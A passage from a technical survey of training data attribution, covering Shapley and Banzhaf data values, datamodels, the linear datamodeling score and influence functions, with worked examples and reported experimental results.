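| (2, 2), (3, 6) | 3.38 |
| All three | 3.29 |

Adding (3, 6) to an empty training set raises the prediction by 4.00. Adding it to one other point raises the prediction by 1.80 or 1.38, depending on the point, which is 1.59 on average. Adding it to both other points raises the prediction by 1.29. The average of 4.00, 1.59 and 1.29 is 2.29, the Shapley value of (3, 6). The same calculation gives 0.60 for (1, 1) and 0.39 for (2, 2). Before rounding, the three values add up to 3.29, the prediction of the full model.

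These values measure something different from leave-one-out retraining. Removing (2, 2) from the full dataset raises the prediction by 0.51, so the point lowers the full model's prediction. Its Shapley value is still positive because training on that point alone raises the prediction from 0 to 2.

### Sampling random orders

Computing the exact Shapley value requires fitting a model to every subset of the training data. That is easy for three points, but 50 points have about $10^{15}$ subsets. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) used sampling to make the calculation feasible for small datasets. They called the result Data Shapley and usually measured a model's accuracy on a test set instead of its answer to one query.

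The method puts the training examples in a random order and adds them one at a time. It retrains after each addition and credits the change to the new example. Averaging these credits over many random orders gives the Shapley value, since each example is equally likely to appear in any position. In the regression, the order (3, 6), (1, 1), (2, 2) produces credits of 4.00, −0.20 and −0.51.

Most examples in an order are added when the training set is already large enough that one more changes the model's score very little. Ghorbani and Zou therefore stop once the score is close enough to the full dataset's score, and give the remaining examples zero credit for that order. They set the tolerance by measuring how much the score varies when they resample the test set.

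On artificial datasets of 4 to 14 points, which are small enough to compute the exact values, the truncated estimates had a correlation of at least 0.984 with those values. On larger artificial datasets, using only the first 25% of each order still gave a rank correlation of around 0.8 with the untruncated values. But truncation biases the result towards small subsets and discards the additions to nearly complete datasets, which are the ones that leave-one-out retraining measures.

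Data Shapley worked well for finding bad data. In one test, 100 of 1,000 clothing images had the wrong label. Checking the images with the lowest values first found the errors much sooner than checking by leave-one-out score, which did about as well as checking in random order. In another test, Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 pictures of skin lesions with a web image search. They dropped the pictures with negative values, gave more weight to the most valuable ones, and retrained the last layer of a network. Accuracy on photographs taken by specialists rose from 29.6% to 37.8%.

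These were small training sets with models that are cheap to train. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, worked out how the cost grows. For a fixed total error over all the values, they give these bounds, up to constant factors:

| Method | Training runs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders | $n^2 \log n$ | The measured number has a limited range |
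| Group testing | $n (\log n)^2$ | The measured number has a limited range |
| Random orders with compressed sensing | $n \log\log n$ | Few values differ much from the average, and more data never hurts |

Suppose the measured number lies between 0 and 1, and we want all 50,000 values to be within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability. The formula of Jia and colleagues then requires about 2,900 random orders, or 145 million training runs. These runs use half the dataset on average, so together they take about as much compute as 73 million runs on the full dataset. This is a worst-case guarantee and a real estimate may converge sooner, but it would have to converge much sooner to be practical for a neural network.

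Group testing reduces the number of training runs by using each run to estimate the values of many examples. For each pair of examples, it estimates the difference between their values using the subsets that contain only one of the two. It then recovers the individual values from these differences and the known total of all the values. Jia and colleagues reported that, on large datasets, this was several orders of magnitude faster than using random orders.

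The advantage seems to be mostly theoretical. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, point out that a subset containing both examples or neither gives no information about the difference between them. Their formula implies that for 50,000 examples, this wastes about 91% of the runs for any given pair. They also cite several studies, including their own, in which group testing was not noticeably more accurate than random orders. Random orders directly measure the effect of adding an example, which reduces the noise when $n$ is small.

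Better estimators now exist. The survey by Deng and colleagues lists a 2024 method by Li and Yu that needs on the order of $n \log n$ runs. It also reports that a simpler method, which compares each subset with its complement, does about as well in practice.

### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, instead of every subset size:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

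The Banzhaf value is named after John Banzhaf, who used it in 1964 to analyse weighted voting. In the regression example, the values are 0.43 for (1, 1), 0.22 for (2, 2) and 2.12 for (3, 6). They add up to 2.76 instead of 3.29.

Choosing a subset at random, with every subset equally likely, is the same as flipping a fair coin for each example. With 50,000 examples, about 95% of such subsets have between 24,780 and 25,220 members. The Banzhaf value is therefore almost the same as Feldman and Zhang's influence with $m = n/2$. The Shapley value instead gives every subset size the same total weight, although Feldman and Zhang describe their $m = n/2$ case as closely related to it. The Banzhaf value also matches the coefficients of a datamodel, a regression that predicts a query's measured number, when each example has a 50% chance of inclusion and the regression has no regularisation.

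Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, estimate the Banzhaf value as Feldman and Zhang do, by subtracting the average result without an example from the average with it, so every run contributes to every example's estimate. They prove that no single way of drawing subsets makes this subtraction work for the Shapley value. For a fixed error in each value, the number of runs needed for the Banzhaf value grows only like $\log n$. The logarithm arises because all $n$ estimates have to be accurate at once.

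Their main claim is that the Banzhaf value is robust to training noise. They took 20 photographs from CIFAR-10, including five with wrong labels, and computed each photograph's value five times with different training seeds. The average rank correlation between repetitions was 0.001 for leave-one-out effects, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

This difference shows only that the Banzhaf ranking was repeatable. Wang and Jia state that the variation came from the training seed alone, which suggests that the repetitions used the same random subsets. If so, any error from an unlucky choice of subsets would also have repeated, raising the correlation without making the ranking more accurate.

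Wang and Jia also give a theoretical argument. They consider a table with the score of every possible subset, and two examples whose effects differ by at least $\tau$ on average at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest disturbance to the table that could reverse the examples' ranking. For leave-one-out effects it is $\tau$, because changing one or two entries is enough. For the Banzhaf value it is $\tau \, 2^{n/2-1}$, and they prove that no other weighting by subset size gives a larger one. The Banzhaf value gives every entry the same weight, which is the best defence because an adversary would disturb the entries with the most weight.

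The exponential growth overstates the gain in robustness, because the size of a disturbance here is its Euclidean length over all $2^n$ entries. Noise of size $s$ in every entry has length $s \, 2^{n/2}$, which grows just as fast as the margin. Wang and Jia also acknowledge that a worst-case guarantee may assume much worse noise than training produces. According to Deng and colleagues, Li and Yu found in 2023 that under one specific noise model, the most robust choice is a weighted Banzhaf value, in which each example's chance of inclusion need not be one half.

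Results on actual tasks were mixed. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in each of 13 datasets and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values. Using the Banzhaf value, they caught more of the flipped labels than with the Shapley value on eight datasets, fewer on four, and the same number on one. On CIFAR-10, 22% of the examples flagged using the Banzhaf value had flipped labels, against 15% for the Shapley value and 10% for random guessing. The Banzhaf value also makes better use of each run, which is the more convincing reason to prefer it.

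### Whether an explanation needs Shapley's axioms

The usual case for the Shapley value rests on fairness. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) attributes much of its popularity to a uniqueness theorem, and *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) gives the same reason. No other measure satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Null player: an example that never changes the result gets a value of zero.
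- Symmetry: two examples that have the same effect on every subset get the same value.
- Additivity: if the measured number is a sum of two others, each example's value is the sum of its values for those two.
- Efficiency: the values of all the examples add up to the result for the full dataset.

All four properties are attractive for dividing money. Jia and colleagues were working with a large American hospital on a market where analysts would pay to train models on patients' records. Such a market has a fixed payment to distribute, so it would be odd for the shares to total more or less than that. Additivity is also useful because one can value the data for each query separately and add up the results for a whole test set.

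Only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency together with the other three axioms. Those three alone don't determine it, even up to a constant factor, because leave-one-out effects also satisfy them. Ghorbani and Zou list only those three and wrongly state that they determine the value up to a constant factor. Any average of effects satisfies the three axioms if its weights are nonnegative, add up to 1, and depend only on the size of the subset. Game theorists call these averages semivalues, and the Banzhaf value is another example.

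In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou (2021) argue that machine learning doesn't need the efficiency axiom. A model's accuracy is rarely an amount of money, and multiplying every value by ten breaks efficiency but leaves the ranking unchanged. They propose semivalues that give more weight to small subsets, on the grounds that the effects on large ones are mostly noise. This weighting may help find bad labels, but large subsets are more useful for explaining the full model's prediction.

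Efficiency can make explanations of a prediction misleading. The values in the regression example have to add up to 3.29 because the empty dataset counts as 0, which was an arbitrary choice. If it counted as 2, the values would be −0.07, −0.27 and 1.63. The ranking would be the same, but (1, 1) and (2, 2) would now count as lowering the prediction. A classifier has a natural starting point, such as the accuracy of random guessing, but its examples' values still have to add up to the full improvement from there to the final model.

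Giving all subset sizes equal weight is also hard to justify here. With 50,000 photographs, a tenth of the weight in each Shapley value goes to models trained on fewer than 5,000 of them. Those models make many mistakes that the deployed model does not, and an example that fixes such a mistake gets credit even if it is redundant in the full dataset.

The best argument on the other side comes from duplicates. Suppose a training set contains several copies of a photograph, and a model gets the query right if and only if it trains on at least one of them. The value of each copy is then:

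| Copies | Leave-one-out | 70% subsets | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

When an example appears twice in the training set, training on random 70% subsets is good enough to detect its influence. When it appears ten times, only the Shapley value is large enough to detect with a few thousand independent measurements, because it also averages over subsets so small that most of the copies are missing. Someone who suspects duplicates can instead train another batch of models on 10% subsets, which requires neither the Shapley axioms nor the compute to estimate a Shapley value. Each of the ten copies would then have an influence of about 0.39, and each run would take a seventh of the compute of a run on a 70% subset.

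Even for payments, the axioms leave some problems unsolved. Duplicating (3, 6) in the regression raises the combined Shapley value of its copies from 2.29 to 2.94, so a contributor could earn more by submitting the same data twice. In *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) raise the related problem that an example's value depends on the dataset it is in, and propose averaging over datasets drawn from the same source. Ghorbani and Zou had already said they did not propose paying people exactly by their Shapley values, and recommended the values mainly for the insight they provide.

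## Predicting retrained models with a regression

Models trained on random subsets of the training data provide a dataset for regression. Each row records which examples a model was trained on and its response to the query, and the regression predicts the response from the list of examples. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name "datamodel" for such a regression. A datamodel predicts the result of training on untried subsets, and researchers now judge attribution methods that need less computation by how well they make the same kind of prediction.

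### Fitting a datamodel

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, such as half of it.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. Run every model on the query and record its margin.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which examples were in the subset.
5. Test the regression on subsets kept out of the fit.

Since the same networks can be used for every query, Ilyas and colleagues used one collection of them to fit 60,000 datamodels, one for each training and test photograph in CIFAR-10. To fit the datamodel for a training photograph, they used only the networks that had not trained on it.

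The margin here is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is positive when the model is right. Feldman and Zhang recorded only whether the model was right, which discards information about its confidence and suits least-squares regression poorly, because the outcome can only be 0 or 1.

The datamodel's prediction for a subset $S$ is a constant plus one coefficient for each example in the subset:

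$$g(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i.$$

With $m$ subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ and recorded margins $f(S_j)$, the fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(g(S_j) - f(S_j)\big)^2 + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\theta_i|.$$

The last term is the lasso penalty, which sets most small coefficients to exactly zero. Ilyas and colleagues chose its strength $\eta$ separately for each query, using held-out models. The penalty matters a lot because the regression has to estimate 50,000 coefficients, most of them tiny compared with the training noise. Without it, a fit to 300,000 networks made worse predictions for new subsets than a fit to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty.

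The three-point regression from earlier is small enough to write out its whole datamodel. Fitting the datamodel without a penalty to the predictions at $x = 2$ for all eight subsets gives a constant of 1.18 and coefficients equal to the Banzhaf values: 0.43 for (1, 1), 0.22 for (2, 2) and 2.12 for (3, 6). For the subset with (1, 1) and (3, 6), the datamodel predicts about 3.7, and the real value is 3.80. For the full dataset it predicts about 3.9, well above the real 3.29, because a sum cannot represent how the points partly replace one another.

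### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each was a ResNet-9, a small image classifier that took 17 seconds to train on one A100 graphics processor, so all 300,000 runs would take about 59 days on a single processor. They also trained between 600,000 and 1.5 million networks for each of three other subset sizes.

To test the datamodels, they drew new halves of the training set, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the margins to remove most of the training noise. The correlation between predicted and average margins was above 0.99. This correlation was computed across many photographs, and some are easy for every network, which raises it whether or not the datamodel captures the effects of the training data. But the fit was also close within the individual photographs they plotted.

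Removing chosen examples from the full training set is a more useful test than training on random halves, because it is closer to what most people want to know. A datamodel's prediction for this is the sum of the removed examples' coefficients. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, choosing them by their coefficients or by other attribution methods, and retrained. Predicted and actual changes in the margin had a correlation of 0.96, and of 0.90 on a dataset of satellite photographs. This is impressive because the datamodels were fitted only to random subsets of a fixed size.

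They then looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test photograph. For a datamodel, the obvious candidates are the images with the largest coefficients. They tested 300 random photographs, and for about half of them, removing fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the training set) was enough to flip the prediction. (They give the figure as 250 or fewer in their more detailed account.) For a fifth of the photographs, fewer than 40 images were enough, while the best competing method needed over 600 to flip the same share.

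Ilyas and colleagues checked this result directly by retraining networks without the chosen images. The average margin fell below zero for over 90% of the 300 photographs, so the result does not depend on trusting the regression. The datamodels may have missed even smaller sets that would have the same effect, so the networks' predictions are at least this fragile.

### What a coefficient means

A coefficient $\theta_i$ estimates the average change in the margin when example $z_i$ is added to a random subset of the size used in the fit. The leave-one-out effect is specific to the full dataset, and the two can have opposite signs. In the three-point regression, the datamodel predicts that removing (2, 2) will lower the prediction by 0.22, but removing it from the full dataset raises the prediction by 0.51.

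The gap depends on the subset size. For a typical photograph with many similar training images, smaller subsets make it possible to detect effects that are hidden in nearly complete ones, as is also the case with duplicates. Larger subsets work better for an unusual photograph that depends on two or three training images, because small ones leave out so many other images that the effect of those few is hard to isolate.

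Ilyas and colleagues found that, for one test photograph, the datamodel fitted on 10% subsets gave its largest coefficients to a set of near-duplicates, while the datamodel fitted on 50% subsets did not give them large coefficients. For other photographs it was the other way round. There is no single correct subset size, so a coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing which size the researchers used.

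With enough runs, an unpenalised regression on whether models trained on random halves of the data answer correctly amounts to Feldman and Zhang's subtraction of averages. In practice, datamodels predicted the behaviour of retrained networks much better than that subtraction did. Ilyas and colleagues investigated three likely reasons: the lasso penalty, the larger number of runs and the use of margins instead of right-or-wrong answers.

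Large coefficients are also a good way to find test photographs that leaked into the training set. Ilyas and colleagues showed crowd workers each CIFAR-10 test photograph next to the ten training images with the largest coefficients. For about 10% of the test set, most of the workers who saw the photograph said one of the ten came from the same scene.

### When only a few examples matter

An ordinary regression needs at least as many rows as it has coefficients, which would mean at least 50,000 training runs for CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues showed that far fewer are enough if only $k$ of the $n$ examples affect the query. The number of runs needed then grows like $k \log n$.

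A counting argument makes this plausible. There are about $2^{251}$ ways to choose 20 examples out of 50,000, so if each run gave one yes-or-no answer, finding the right 20 would take about 251 runs. Doubling the dataset adds only 20 runs. Real runs are noisy and give less information, but the number needed grows similarly.

Lin and colleagues' estimator differs from a datamodel mainly in that it mixes subset sizes by drawing a new inclusion probability $p$ for each run. Ordinary 0-or-1 indicators are unsuitable here because they would be correlated, since runs with a high $p$ tend to include more examples. The estimator codes an included example as $1/p$ and an excluded one as $-1/(1-p)$, both divided by a constant. These values average to zero at every $p$ and are uncorrelated between examples. With unlimited runs, each coefficient therefore equals the example's average effect over the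 chosen mix of subset sizes, up to a known factor.

With $M$ runs, the total error of the lasso estimate is at most a constant times $\sqrt{k \log n / M}$. The same method estimates Shapley values at the same rate if $p$ can take almost any value between 0 and 1, few of the Shapley values are nonzero, and more data never hurts. The best earlier bound under similar assumptions, from Jia and colleagues, was on the order of $n \log\log n$ runs.

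Lin and colleagues tested the method on models they had poisoned. They knew which training examples caused the wrong prediction, so they could count how many the regression found. To avoid false positives, they gave every real example an extra decoy column, drawn in the same way but with no effect on training. Any coefficient on a decoy is noise, so they selected only the real examples whose coefficients clearly stood out from those of the decoys.

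| Test | $n$ | Poisoned ($k$) | Training runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, subtle changes to images | 4,960 | 10 | 980 | 96% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 49,970 | 20 | 2,500 | 95% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 50,000 | 50 | 12,500 | 97% | 54% |
| Handwritten digits, grouped by writer | 3,578 | 10 | 1,900 | 100% | 79% |

Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged. The runs in the top row took especially little compute because they retrained only the last layer of a network. Nearly all the flagged examples were poisoned, but in the two red-square tests the method missed over 40% of the poisoned examples.

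The results depended heavily on the choice of subset sizes. When Lin and colleagues included each example with probability 0.5, recall on the test with 50 poisoned images fell to 3%, probably because a random half of the data still contains enough poisoned images for the attack to work.

These tests suit the method because the experimenters chose $k$ and kept it small. For an ordinary prediction, nobody knows $k$ in advance, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that exact sparsity probably does not hold in practice. The number of runs needed also grows in proportion to $k$. If 200 examples matter, as the fragile CIFAR-10 predictions suggest, the ratio of runs to $k \log_2 n$ from the test with 50 poisoned images implies about 50,000 runs.

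The guarantee weakens if the other examples have small effects instead of none. Let $\sigma_k$ be the sum of the absolute effects of all examples outside the top $k$. The error bound from Lin and colleagues then cannot fall below about $\sigma_k / \sqrt{k}$, up to a constant, however many runs one adds. Suppose that 20 examples have large effects and the other 49,980 each change the query's score by 0.0001. The small effects add up to about 5.0, so the bound cannot fall below about 1.1, which makes it useless for a score that only ranges from 0 to 1.

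The estimator may still find the 20 large effects in such a case, because the floor limits what they can prove, and the actual results may be better. In a test on a small set of handwritten digits, their estimates of Shapley values were at least as accurate as those of competing methods when there were few runs. With more than 50 runs per training example, which is more than most people can do, a standard regression without the sparsity assumption was slightly more accurate. They suspect this was because there were many small effects.

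### Where adding up fails

A linear datamodel gives each example the same effect whatever else is in the subset, which is wrong for duplicates and for examples that are useful only together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case with four groups of training data, where the model succeeds only if it trains on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4.

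No set of coefficients can rank the pairs of groups correctly. Groups 1 and 3 together succeed while groups 1 and 2 together fail, so group 3 needs a larger coefficient than group 2. But groups 2 and 4 together succeed while groups 3 and 4 together fail, so group 2 needs a larger coefficient than group 3.

Heidari and colleagues built a training task with this structure. A small language model had to do a chain of three additions, such as 2 to 6 to 13 to 16, and each of 24 groups of data taught one kind of step. Several groups taught the same step, but the model needed every step. After 1,024 training runs, a linear datamodel had a normalised squared error of 0.669 on new subsets, where always guessing the average normally scores about 1. Their own datamodel, which can also multiply the indicators together, had an error of 0.071.

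They designed that task to be hard for a linear fit. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an existing language model, on made-up associations between sports and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance on new subsets and a single fit of their method explained 67%. Both figures varied by several percentage points with the subsets used for fitting, so the improvement is modest.

It is therefore surprising that linear datamodels work so well on CIFAR-10, and Ilyas and colleagues say they have very little justification for it. The number of examples may partly explain it. If 100 photographs can replace one another, a random half of the training set almost always contains between 40 and 60 of them, and over such a narrow range even a strongly curved relationship looks like a straight line. With three interchangeable groups, a random half may contain anything from none to all three,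 so the curve is easy to see. If this is right, linear datamodels should be least reliable for measuring the effects of a few large data sources, as one would do to divide payments between publishers.

### The linear datamodeling score

Datamodels are accurate but need tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs, so most people will use a method that takes less compute and want to know how much accuracy they lose. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed what has become the standard test. They objected that judging a method by its top-ranked examples is subjective, and that success at one task, such as finding bad labels, may be poor evidence of success at others. Their linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well any attribution method, used as if it were a datamodel, predicts the behavior of retrained models.

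Let $\tau_i$ be the score that a method gives to example $z_i$ for a query. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the measured numbers from models trained on $M$ random subsets of equal size:

$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation of } \Big(\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Big)_{j=1}^{M} \text{ and } \big(f(S_j)\big)_{j=1}^{M}.$$

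Researchers usually average the score over many queries. A score of 1 means the method ranks all the subsets correctly, and a score near 0 means it does no better than chance.

As an illustration, suppose a training set has four examples, A to D, and a method scores them 4, 1, 0 and −2. We train a model on every pair:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual margin | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
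| A, B | 5 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| A, C | 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| A, D | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| B, C | 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 4 |
| B, D | −1 | 5 | −0.3 | 6 |
| C, D | −2 | 6 | 0.2 | 5 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is $1 - 6 \times 4 / (6 \times 35) \approx 0.89$.

The LDS depends only on the order of the predictions. Multiplying accurate scores by ten would leave it unchanged but make the predicted effects ten times too large. This doesn't matter for ranking examples, but a method with a high LDS could still be useless for predicting how far a margin will fall. The LDS is also computed on random subsets, usually half the dataset, whereas most users want to remove a few chosen examples from the full dataset. And because the LDS always adds up individual scores, a method can't raise it by correctly detecting interactions between examples.

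Computing the LDS requires retraining even when the attribution method doesn't. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 models are enough, because the average over many queries stabilizes quickly. With the usual five seeds per subset, 300 subsets require 1,500 training runs. That is still far less compute than fitting a datamodel takes, and the same models can be used to test any number of methods. TRAK matched datamodels on this test with 100 to 1,000 times less compute. But even 100 retrainings are infeasible for a large language model, so nearly all published scores come from small models.

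### How training noise lowers the score

Training noise is unrelated to a method's predictions, so it increases the variance of the results without changing their covariance with the predictions. With $R$ seeds per subset, this multiplies the method's correlation with the results by the factor from earlier, $1/\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance.

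The factor is exact for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Vary and colleagues measured a $\lambda$ of 3.43 on CIFAR-10, so with five seeds even a perfect method is limited to a correlation of about 0.77. The LDS uses rank correlation instead, for which their conversion formula for normally distributed results gives a slightly lower limit of about 0.75.

Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare. Suppose a method has a Pearson score of 0.40 with five seeds on both CIFAR-10 and the GPT-2 task. Without noise, its score would be about 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.42 on the GPT-2 task, where $\lambda$ is only 0.39. Comparisons between methods on the same retrained models are safer, because the noise shrinks every method's score for a given query by the same factor.

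### Getting the score from fewer runs

Training more seeds per subset would reduce the noise, but it uses up runs that could have gone to more subsets. In November 2026, Vary and colleagues published a method that needs fewer runs because it measures the noise and subtracts it. Two seeds per subset are enough, because the size of the noise can be estimated from the typical difference between them.

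For example, suppose the two-seed averages have a variance of 2.0 across subsets, and the variance between seeds on the same subset is 2.4. Averaging two seeds halves the seed variance to 1.2, so the real variance between subsets is 0.8. If the observed correlation is 0.40, the corrected correlation is $0.40 \times \sqrt{2.0/0.8} \approx 0.63$.

The error of the corrected score provably shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the total number of runs. For plain averaging, the best proven rate is $N^{-1/3}$, even with the ideal number of seeds. Under these bounds, reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many runs with the correction and 1,000 times as many without it.

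The same idea can reproduce the standard five-seed score, for comparison with older papers. One estimates the noise from two seeds, then calculates how much would remain after averaging five. Vary and colleagues tested this on an image classifier and two language models, and matched the accuracy of real five-seed averaging with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings. Most of the gain comes from using two seeds instead of five, which cuts retrainings by a factor of 2.5 if the number of subsets stays the same.

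Using few subsets causes a separate error, because a rank correlation calculated from a small sample tends to be too close to zero. If the true score is 0.45 and the data are normally distributed, the expected result is about 0.013 too low with 32 subsets and 0.04 too low with 10. Averaging over thousands of queries does not help, because the error has the same direction for most of them. Vary and colleagues removed it with a formula Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948, which combines Spearman's correlation with Kendall's, a measure based on how many pairs of subsets are in the right order. With the formula, 32 subsets on CIFAR-10 gave as accurate a score as 96 did without it.

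With only four subsets, the typical error was 3.2% of the score from all 300. That figure is for an average over 2,000 queries, with 40 seeds per subset. But four subsets are almost useless for measuring how well a method explains a single prediction.

Some of these corrections assume that the predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution. Vary and colleagues use this assumption to convert between the Pearson and Spearman versions. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of seeds, the conversion was off by at most 0.006. The largest errors were on the GPT-2 task, where the results were visibly not normal. Vary and colleagues have released their retrained models' outputs, 12,000 runs for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 for each language task, so others can score new attribution methods on these three tasks without retraining any models.

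## Estimating the effect from gradients at the final model

At the end of training, the gradients of all the training examples roughly cancel. Removing one example upsets this balance, and the parameters would have to move a little to restore it. An influence function estimates how far they would move, using only the trained model. Frank Hampel introduced the idea to statistics in 1974.

### Reweighting one example

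Suppose that training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the smallest weighted loss $\sum_j w_j \ell_j(\theta)$. Here $\ell_j$ is the loss on example $z_j$, and every weight $w_j$ starts at 1. The derivation has four steps:

1. At the minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero, so $\sum_j w_j \nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta) = 0$.
2. A small change in $w_i$ moves the minimum, but the gradient must be zero at the new minimum too. Differentiating the equation with respect to $w_i$ therefore gives $\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta) + H \, \frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_i} = 0$, where $H = \sum_j w_j \nabla^2 \ell_j(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian.
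3. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives $\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_i} = -H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$.
4. By the chain rule, the query's measured number $f$ changes at the rate $-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$.

Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, which flips the sign. The estimate of the leave-one-out effect is then

$$\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta),$$

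or query gradient times inverse Hessian times example gradient.

The Hessian is a square table with one row and one column per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss's slope for one parameter changes as another parameter changes. Together, the entries describe how sharply the loss curves in every direction around the minimum. The push from removing one example hardly moves the parameters where the loss curves steeply, because the loss on the other examples rises quickly there, but it moves them a long way where the loss is nearly flat. A push of 1 moves the parameters 0.01 in a direction with curvature 100, and 100 in a direction with curvature 0.01. Multiplying the push by the inverse Hessian converts it to a distance in all directions at once.

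### Why the estimate is too small

In the three-point regression, the model is $y = \beta x$, the points are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and the query is the prediction at $x = 2$. If the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian is $1 + 4 + 9 = 14$. The gradient for (3, 6) is minus its x-value times its residual, $-3 \times 1.07 = -3.21$, and the query gradient is 2. The influence-function estimate of the change in the prediction from removing (3, 6) is $2 \times (-3.21) / 14 = -0.46$, but refitting without the point lowers the prediction by 1.29.

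| Point removed | Influence function | One-step Newton | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.09 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| (2, 2) | +0.37 | +0.51 | +0.51 |
| (3, 6) | −0.46 | −1.29 | −1.29 |

The influence function gives the right sign for every point but always underestimates the size of the effect, most of all for the point with the most leverage. It uses the rate at which the prediction changes with a point's weight at the full dataset, but this rate changes as the weight is reduced. For (3, 6), the rate is 0.46 per unit of weight at full weight and rises to 3.6 as the weight falls to zero, because the other two points constrain the fitted line less than all three did.

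In the earlier example with the average of 1, 2 and 6, the straight-line estimate was too large, even though the influence function underestimates the shift in the average, giving 1 instead of 1.5. The measured number was a squared error, whose slope flattens and then reverses as the average falls. The straight-line estimate treats that slope as constant, and the resulting overestimate outweighed the effect of underestimating the shift.

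The one-step Newton formula fixes the problem with the parameters by using the curvature of the remaining examples:

$$\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top \, H_{-i}^{-1} \, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

Newton's method approximates the loss by a parabola and moves to its lowest point. Squared error is already a parabola for a linear regression, so one step gives the exact answer. Removing (3, 6) changes the Hessian from 14 to 5, so the exact effect is $2 \times (-3.21)/5 = -1.29$.

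Inverting a new Hessian for every example would take a lot of computation, but regression-type models don't require it. In these models, each example adds curvature in only one direction, so the Newton formula reduces to the influence function divided by $1 - h_i$, where $h_i$ is the leverage. The exact leave-one-out formula uses the same correction. The statistician Daryl Pregibon applied it to logistic regression in 1981, with the leverage $h_i = p_i (1 - p_i) \, x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability. In logistic regression the result is only approximate, because the curvature changes as the parameters move.

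### Rescaled influence functions

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes making this division routine. It computes the one-step Newton estimate for each example and adds up the estimates to predict the effect of removing a group of examples. For regression-type models, this takes only slightly more compute than ordinary influence functions.

They tested the method on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on fixed features, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and refitted the model. The ordinary influence function underestimated the resulting change in almost every case, while the rescaled version was close to the actual change. They also added a mislabelled copy of a test photograph to a training set of cars and trucks. The ordinary influence function understated how much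 this example changed the prediction, so someone using it to screen for poisoned data could miss the example.

The correction matters when there are many parameters per example. Without regularisation, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. The spam task had 3,294 features and 4,137 emails, so the average leverage would be about 0.8, and dividing by $1 - 0.8$ multiplies the estimate by five. The real models had mild regularisation, which lowers the leverage. With 512 features and 40,000 film reviews, the average is about 0.013 and the correction is negligible.

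A second paper gives a theory of the size of the errors. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, analyse logistic regression with $d$ normally distributed features, when $k$ of the $n$ examples are removed at random and both $k$ and $d$ are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. Up to logarithmic factors, the average error of the Newton step in the parameters is $kd/n^2$. The average gap between the Newton step and the influence function is

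$$\frac{\sqrt{kd}\,(k + d)}{n^2}.$$

For a single example, the influence function's error is therefore larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, which is ten with 100 features. Earlier proofs assumed that the loss is strongly curved everywhere, which is often false in practice. The new proof assumes this only near the end of the Newton step.

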